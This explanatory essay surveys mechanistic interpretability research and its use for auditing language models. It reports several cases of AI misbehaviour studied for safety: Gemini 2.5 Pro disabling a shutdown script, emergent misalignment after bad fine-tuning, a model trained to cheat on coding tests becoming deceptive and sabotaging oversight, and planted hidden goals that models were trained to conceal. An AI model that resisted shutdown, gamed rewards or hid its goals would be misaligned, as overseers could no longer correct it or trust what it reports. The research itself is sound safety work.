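An auditor who could read a model the way a programmer reads source code could look for the cause of a rare failure without waiting for the failure to appear in tests. Researchers in the most ambitious branch of mechanistic interpretability are trying to make this possible by working out everything a network computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, compares the job to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where a programmer starts with machine instructions and recovers readable code.

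In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that fully reverse-engineering a neural network could support safety claims such as "a model will never lie", which no number of passed tests can establish. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers might be able to go through them all and draw conclusions about everything the model could do. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and he thinks it has a significant chance of failing.

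Olah also explains why he starts with the smallest parts, which critics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott consider the wrong level. Researchers who begin with a plausible idea about a network can easily find false support for it. Suppose they expect an image-recognition network to contain a detector for dogs' heads. A probe will seem to find one a layer too early, because that layer already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. Olah wants a foundation against which researchers can check such claims. He doesn't expect researchers to work with the smallest parts forever, any more than programmers write everything in machine code.

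Olah hopes that a large model, like a large database, can be understood because it has a structure, and he does not expect researchers to study millions of features one at a time. In image networks, many features come in families, such as the same curve at different angles, and similar features appear in different networks. But researchers need to find the features before they can sort them into families, and superposition may hide them.

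### How three features fit into two dimensions

Suppose part of a network has only two neurons, but it would help the network to keep track of three things: whether a text mentions Texas, whether it is in French and whether it contains computer code. The network could give Texas and French a neuron each and ignore code. It could also represent each feature as a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

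- Texas = (1, 0)
- French = (−0.5, 0.87)
- code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of the two neurons. The network reads a feature by multiplying the current activations by that feature's numbers and adding the results. A text about Texas produces the activations (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the other features. If the network then sets negative readings to zero, a common step in neural networks, it correctly gets 1 for Texas and 0 for the others.

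Features interfere with each other when they appear together. A French text about Texas produces (0.5, 0.87), and each feature registers at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out, and the result is the same as for a text with none of them.

This tradeoff is worthwhile if the features are rare. If each of three features appears independently in one text out of 100, about 300 texts in 10,000 contain at least one feature, but only about three contain more than one. The network can represent an extra feature, with an error in about 1% of the texts where any feature appears.

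This also makes the researcher's work harder. The first neuron is positive for Texas and negative for two unrelated things, French and code. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If she studied only this neuron, she would learn little about how the network represents French.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements from artificial data. When the features were rare enough, a network with two dimensions stored five of them in the shape of a pentagon. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model with thousands of neurons in a layer could in principle store millions of features there. Researchers have recently reopened the question of whether real models do this.

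### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If a network does overlap its features, a sparse autoencoder might separate them. This second network has to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features while using only a few at a time. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + β(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the first term is the reconstruction error. Each f is the strength of one feature and can't be negative, and β sets the size of the penalty for using features. The autoencoder builds x̂ by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. It learns the directions, but researchers fix their length at one.

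The penalty on feature strengths untangles the features. If the autoencoder described a French text, (−0.5, 0.87), with one direction for each neuron, it would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, giving a penalty of 1.37β. With the true French direction, it needs a single feature of strength 1, giving a penalty of only β. Over many texts, training therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the directions the network uses, provided that the network represents things as a few directions at a time.

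The same penalty also guarantees some error. If a feature has true strength a, the value of f that minimises the loss is a − β/2, or zero if that is negative. With β at 0.2, the autoencoder records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and leaves out any feature weaker than 0.1. Later designs instead limit the number of active features, which avoids the shrinking, but they still drop any features beyond that limit.

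A researcher who studies the autoencoder is studying its reconstruction, x̂, which may leave out something the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. On the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured, a tenfold cut in computing power raises the loss by only about 12%, so a reconstruction can look quite accurate while omitting much of what the model learned. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders in several layers, which can raise the loss further.

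Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, basically agreed with Bushnaq. He proposed also judging autoencoders by how well people can explain when each feature activates. Autoencoders have had trouble by this measure too. Claflin writes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that they consistently fail to eliminate polysemantic features even when they reconstruct activations well.

A list of separate features may also miss the structure of some of what a model has learned. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes models that represent the days of the week as a loop and historical years as a smooth curve. An autoencoder might divide the loop into seven features, and a researcher who looked at them one by one could miss that Sunday leads back to Monday.

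### From features to circuits

To explain a computation, researchers need to identify a model's features and also learn how those features act on one another. Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues described in March 2025, is the best-known attempt to map these interactions in a large commercial model. Free software for making such traces followed within about two months, according to Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* (2025).

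The method uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, which is trained to imitate what a layer does to its input. The team built a copy of the model with transcoder features in place of the neurons. For each prompt, they added corrections wherever the copy differed from the original, so that both gave the same output. They also kept attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on, as it was in the original on that prompt. The effects of features on one another then add up, so the team could calculate how much each one contributed to the next and delete the minor ones. This is how they found the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

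Both steps leave something unexplained. The corrections appear in the finished diagram as contributions with no known meaning, and because the team took attention as given, the diagram doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. So even on the quarter of prompts where Lindsey and colleagues succeeded, they explained only part of the mechanism. That success rate is enough for exploratory work, such as a biologist's study of a new organism, but much too low for an inspector who has to certify that a model will never do something.

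In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent tangled computations by training small language models with nearly all of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made the network more likely to keep its computations separate.

One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model did this in a way a person can follow. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention step later copies that information to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

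Gao compares such circuits with one that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for choosing her name contained more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the researchers didn't try to explain the ordinary neurons. According to Gao, the sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

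Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test of whether a circuit is sufficient. In this kind of test, researchers fix everything outside the circuit at its average value and see whether the model can still do the task. Wang and colleagues took their averages from similar prompts, which preserves anything those prompts have in common, such as the need for a name at the end. Gao's team took averages from ordinary text, so the circuit had to do more of the task by itself.

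As Gao says, the comparison isn't quite fair, because Wang and colleagues had to explain a network that already existed, while his team could make a new one that was easier to explain. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so no company is likely to build its leading product this way. Gao hopes instead to make a fully understandable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, from 2018, and to learn from it how to make an understandable GPT-2.

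### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind publicly gave up on complete reverse-engineering. Gao defended it the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

Gao compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by making it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and the picture she builds up may be wrong. When she opens a debugger and sees the program's actual state, she often finds that several of her assumptions were false. He expects mechanistic understanding to help most when outside evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, such as that a model is honest and that it is scheming.

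His other argument is about future models, which will probably be very different from today's. When someone fixes software by changing settings until it works, the fix can stop working at any time. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. This is plausible, but the developer only needs to understand whatever the safety method depends on, not the whole model.

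According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures that researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. One strict test of an explanation is to replace a network's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts and measure how well the network still performs. Another is to swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Gao sees the zero scores as room for progress, and he'd like the field to give more credit for a modest result on a hard test than for an impressive one on an easy test. Until some technique scores above zero, though, researchers can't use the strictest measures to tell whether the field is getting closer to its goal.

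A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding makes sense as a goal. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, the commenter argues, it is out of reach, because a good model absorbs much of the world's detail, which is more than anyone can hold in mind.

The commenter argues that an auditor who looks up only the part of a network she needs, as programmers do with the Linux kernel, can't be certain of her answer unless she also knows that nothing hidden elsewhere overturns it. This difficulty arises in practice. When researchers disable one component, later ones sometimes compensate for it, and some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the model supports. An auditor who studied a single component could easily misjudge what it contributes.

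She could settle for an answer that is well supported rather than certain. The commenter accepts that this might be achievable but wonders how it would differ from the pragmatic approach Gao opposes. The commenter likes most of the research Gao recommends and thinks it is more likely than other work to apply to very different models. So the commenter and Gao disagree mostly about whether to describe the goal as full understanding, which affects what anyone should promise about it.

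### Explanations that people don't have to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, avoids the limits of human memory by not requiring that people understand the explanation. It wants an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate how often the network will behave in a given way, even if that behaviour is too rare to appear in any sample.

Suppose a model does something dangerous only when three internal features are active together, and each is independently active on one input in 1,000. The dangerous behaviour then occurs about once in a billion inputs, so a tester who ran a million would almost certainly never see it. But she would see each feature about 1,000 times, and if she knew that the behaviour required all three, she could multiply their rates to calculate how often it occurs.

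That calculation assumes the two features are independent. If the second feature is active in half the inputs that activate the first, the danger arises once in two million inputs, 500 times as often as calculated. ARC's researchers therefore want a method that starts by assuming quantities are unrelated, then corrects the estimate for each connection it finds in the network. They call this a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone discovers another connection.

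This could help with the secret phrases that Jones and colleagues' forecasts miss, because whatever lets the model recognise such a phrase must be somewhere in its weights.

The early results are mixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested several methods on small language models with up to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activations did better than simple sampling. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search, did better still. But these methods work only if the search can find such inputs, which is hard when the input must contain a well-chosen secret phrase.

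ARC has since moved to much smaller networks. In January 2026, it released AlgZoo, a collection of models with eight to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers count a network as understood if they can work out its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on examples. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters and handles lists of three numbers. Despite substantial effort, they failed to understand a 432-parameter network that handles lists of ten.

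This is a very demanding standard, since an explanation has to account for the network's mistakes as well as its general method. Networks this small may also be unusually messy for their size, because they have to perform a task with so few units. Even so, leading models have billions of times as many parameters as the one ARC failed to fully explain. Anyone who says researchers are close to fully explaining a language model should be able to say why this small network is so hard to explain.

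### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Much of this work assumes that networks are tangled. Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped persuade the field of this. When he worked with Olah at OpenAI, he helped find the best-known evidence for superposition. In October 2026 he changed his mind, and he argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread that evidence.

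The evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another part of the network, a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata rechecked this and found that no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no second published example with the right structure.

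When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata also retrained the network with ordinary improvements that designers have since adopted for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. He could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. This suggests that the original neurons were hard to interpret because of a flaw in the network's design, rather than a general law about neural networks.

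This network may have had little need for superposition, since it sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and its last layer has about 1,000 channels. But Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they run out of room, the small versions should have had many such neurons. Instead, their neurons stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is good evidence about image classifiers, but language models are a harder test because they have far more to represent.

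For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts neuron poles, which means that he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately:

| Kind of neuron pole | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

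In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by their most generous measure. He credits better tools and newer models for the difference.

He thinks most neurons that still seem to have several functions developed them step by step. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected unrelated things.

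Cammarata says the 90% figure changes with how many weak activations he counts and what he considers to be one thing. His examples include a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. He had left the number out of an earlier draft but restored it because reviewers felt lost without one. Other researchers group a neuron's responses differently. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that divides them into distinct groups, such as words about causes and certain uses of prepositions, and explains each group separately. Cammarata might count some of those groups as extensions of a single function.

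He calls the essay a "working hypothesis", but much of the reaction was less cautious. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI and Goodfire both had an interest in the matter. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the two companies had been discussing a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

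Other interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, includes three of their replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

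Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far and that he wasn't offering a full solution.

### The evidence since October

Potts's charge that the essay is a hunch has become harder to defend. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, presents Goodfire's technical results. It tests whether descriptions of neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, can predict what those neurons do. Given only a description written by an AI agent, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is a good sign that the descriptions weren't just summaries of the examples.

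Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

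If researchers can work with neurons directly, they don't need a second network and they avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which would be a real advance. But they introduce a related error when they simplify the model by ignoring weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron matters most when it activates strongly, and that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step with a rise of only 2.9% in the loss. On Kaplan's scaling curve, that rise is equivalent to training the model with slightly more than half the computing power. This is far better than Bushnaq's figures for autoencoders, but a good deal of what the model learned still seems to depend on the weak activations.

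The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. So even if every neuron were perfectly clear, an explanation of one step would get longer as models grew.

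### Would legible neurons explain the model?

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right, because they measure different things. Cammarata is counting neurons whose job someone can name, while Hilton is judging how much of the model's inner workings anyone understands. Researchers could name the job of nearly every neuron and still not understand how the neurons together produce the model's behaviour.

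Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. The 2% to 4% that Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand come to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, easily enough to contain a dangerous mechanism. Goodfire uses AI agents because a person who spent one minute on each of the other poles would need more than 25 working years to read them all.

A description can also identify a neuron's job without reliably predicting when it will activate. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on one passage in 1,000, and that the 95% accuracy means a 5% error rate both on passages that strongly activate it and on those that don't. Out of 1,000 ordinary passages, the description would pick out the right one but also about 50 wrong ones. It would still tell a researcher a lot about what the neuron is for, but it wouldn't let her work out in her head what the model would do.

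She would also need to know how the neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap find that models store facts across many neurons, so no single neuron's description contains the fact. The descriptions don't cover attention either. Cammarata acknowledges that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and nobody has settled what a circuit is. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began *Slouching Towards Interpretability* as an essay about how training selects circuits, but came to think the real difficulty was saying where one circuit stops and another begins.

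For safety, the rare cases matter most. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. "Colorado" is a good short description of that neuron and would be right nearly every time, but an auditor would also want to know about the tornadoes. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, Elhage and colleagues originally wanted to reverse-engineer models because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations.

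ARC's networks show that even a very small network can be far from fully understood. One has 432 parameters and 16 internal units, and a researcher can watch every unit as the network processes any list of numbers. ARC's team still can't derive from the weights how often the network will be wrong.

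## How useful is partial understanding?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models. The team thinks researchers can make AI safer while leaving most of a model unexplained, as long as they keep checking that what they learn helps with a real task.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that matters for future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't study future models yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. For this goal, they could take a current model that behaves better in tests and try to remove the difference. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the North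 Star.

They then start with the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt, reading the chain of thought or fitting a probe, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals.

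Researchers can also follow their curiosity, but the team suggests a limit of about two weeks. After that, they should use what they have learned to predict the result of a new experiment, or move on.

The team lost confidence in full reverse-engineering for several reasons. The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away, and networks still compensate when researchers disable a part. Much of the behaviour that matters now also unfolds over long chains of thought and many tool calls, which most existing techniques handle poorly. The team doesn't say that full reverse-engineering is impossible, and it wants some researchers to keep trying.

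Pragmatic researchers think networks have a readable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Nearly all the field's successes have come from the readable part. These researchers are betting that they can make models safe by working with that part and limiting the damage the rest can do. This seems a good bet for common failures but a riskier one for rare failures, because a rule of thumb that matters once in a million inputs is likely to be in the messy part.

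### Where sparse autoencoders lost and where they helped

DeepMind's team adopted proxy tasks partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly better score would allow researchers to do.

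The team learned more by testing autoencoders on tasks. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, the team judges that a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts did best. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) cite a similar result from the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

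Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. While studying why models make things up, two researchers working with DeepMind's team unexpectedly found features that were active when the model recognised the person or thing in the question. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to a simple question.

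A researcher who can name what she wants to detect can collect examples of it and fit a probe. If she can't name it, she can't collect examples, but a list of features may at least help her decide where to look.

### Emergent misalignment

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) followed up a puzzling discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who had trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 requests for Python code with code that contained security holes. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

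Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect.

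These experiments established when the effect happens but not why a lesson about cars should spread to banks. To find out, the team used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after the bad training:

1. They gave both versions 44 questions that tend to bring out misbehaviour, and measured how much each of 2.1 million features had strengthened. They kept 1,000 that had strengthened a lot.
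2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000, and picked the ten that most strongly made it misbehave while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent.
3. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly, to work out what each one represented.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it made the badly trained models misbehave less. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

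A possible explanation is that a model can get better at producing bad car advice either by learning something specific about cars or by strengthening a character who would give bad advice about anything. Its pre-training data already contained many such characters. Strengthening one also affects the model's answers about money, medicine and power.

### What the persona explanation predicted

An explanation is more convincing if it reveals something that tests of behaviour miss. Wang and colleagues trained each model on 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of good and bad ones between models.

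| Training data | Persona feature rises substantially | Tests show misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Code, partly insecure | with 5% bad examples | with 75% |
| Health advice, partly subtly wrong | with 5% bad examples | with 25% |

A model trained on 300 bad examples scored zero on the tests, so only a developer who monitored the feature would have had a warning. It is less clear that she needed one at that point, since the model was still behaving well on the test questions. The feature is most useful as an early sign of what will happen if more bad data gets in.

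A second result is stronger evidence. OpenAI had also trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before the training. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. So the feature's activity was a sign of a problem that the main test had missed, and this problem was different in kind from the behaviour that had led researchers to the feature.

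The effect was also easy to reverse. After about 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. A similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original problem, brought the rate down to 0.5%. This fits the idea that the bad training had mostly changed which persona the model adopted. But a developer could have found this fix by trying it, without knowing about personas. The fix was also incomplete, because some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after further training, and the model that got health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that got secure code.

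Later work filled in parts of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the bad training also weakens other features, and that reactivating some of these makes the model behave well again, so the first account covered only half of the change. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering with single features. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. This is a start on a training explanation, but the decisive test would be to train a model without those stories.

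Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could provoke it with a short list of questions, and were looking for the effects of a brief, narrow period of training. An auditor may have none of these advantages.

### The hidden-goal audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave four teams a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret goal and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training by imitating human raters.

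To plant the goal, Marks and colleagues first trained the model on made-up documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. Two of the supposed errors were preferring recipes with chocolate and marking down answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five and new ones it read about in a prompt, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit those 47. The team also trained it to keep its goal secret when questioned.

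Three of the four teams could study the model's internals and search its training data, as a developer's own auditors could, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the goal.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, clever questioning and searches of the training data. All of them reached the answer through the small set of documents about reward models' errors. The fastest team found those documents with an autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler search for passages with related meanings would have been enough. They also identified other ways of using autoencoders that worked better than this search.

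The contest showed that auditors with full access can find a hidden goal they know nothing about in advance. It gave much less evidence that anyone can read a goal from a model's internals. The fourth team had neither the internals nor the data, so we can't tell from its failure which it needed more. Google DeepMind admires the study but doubts that the winning methods would work on a real hidden goal, since there may be no documents that spell it out.

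Anthropic has since built AuditBench, a larger collection of 56 models with planted behaviours that they were trained not to confess. An AI investigator sometimes benefited from tools for looking inside the models, but it did best with tools that prompted them from outside in many different ways. Models trained on made-up documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. The original contest relied heavily on such documents, so it may have been easier than a typical audit.

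### Turning activations into sentences

An auditor who can't find a revealing document has to get the secret from the model itself. One way is to train a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did in *Activation Oracles*. When they tested an oracle on a model playing Taboo, which gave hints about the word "tree" without saying it, the oracle revealed the word.

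But a question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may just guess that it does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no question. They use two copies of the model under study. The first takes an activation and writes a description of it, and the second has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately. The team scores the result by the fraction of variance explained:

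FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the description was no help, and a score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The team's systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can be connected to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house", though some of the new lines were garbled.

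The team also repeated the hidden-goal audit with an AI agent as the auditor. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent that could read these descriptions found the goal 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The agent's success with the descriptions is better evidence than the first contest that a goal can be read from a model, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time still needs other methods. When the agent could search only the pre-training documents, it often found the made-up study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing.

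The model that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the suspect model, so it had also learned about reward models' errors and may have drawn partly on its own memory. This matters to anyone who treats the description as a reading of the activation, though not to an auditor who only wants a lead.

### Are the descriptions true?

Training rewards descriptions that help the copy rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In an early version of the method, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Slava Chalnev, who invented that version, thought this mostly showed that the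 round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides the clearest test, using Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. Before the main training, the copy of the model that writes descriptions learns their format from examples written by Claude. The experimenters asked Claude to make these examples false.

| Starting examples | Final reconstruction score | Claims that fit the text |
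|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two systems rebuilt activations almost equally well, though one system's descriptions were almost entirely false. In the ordinary system, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during training, while the reconstruction score rose. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed to rebuild the activation.

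Anthropic's larger system was more accurate. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were right, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes, especially those that recur from one word to the next, and confirming anything important by another method.

There is also good evidence that the descriptions contain information beyond the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so the system can't merely have been reconstructing the nearby text from the activation and commenting on that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes for oracles.

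Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. The model nearly always did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Its activations apparently contained clues that it couldn't use when asked directly.

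Their other results are less encouraging for auditors. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and used the descriptions to judge whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Auditors need to answer this sort of causal question, but scores on it stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the team's changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

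Adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements did reduce false claims. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. But the judge that assigned the rewards could check only claims about the text. It couldn't check claims about the model's thoughts, which auditors care about most, because nobody has a list of a model's true thoughts to compare them with.

### Using internals to guide training

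Researchers might also use what they see inside a model to change what it learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes checking which features each training example would strengthen and allowing only some of those changes. Its example is a model learning arithmetic from text written in pirate-speak. Ordinary training teaches the model both arithmetic and pirate-speak. A developer who could label the changes might keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate-speak. A language model could also select the changes, using a written set of principles.

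Goodfire says that deleting the pirate direction from each weight update fails because the examples still reward pirate-speak, so the model learns another way to produce it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who worked with DeepMind's team, had the same problem when they tried deleting unwanted directions from updates. They instead removed the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training, which prevented emergent misalignment without changing the training data.

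Goodfire's own early result concerns hallucinations, the false statements that models invent. The company used a probe that detects them to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained against a detector may learn to fool it, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could change what it wrote, but not how the frozen copy processed the text.

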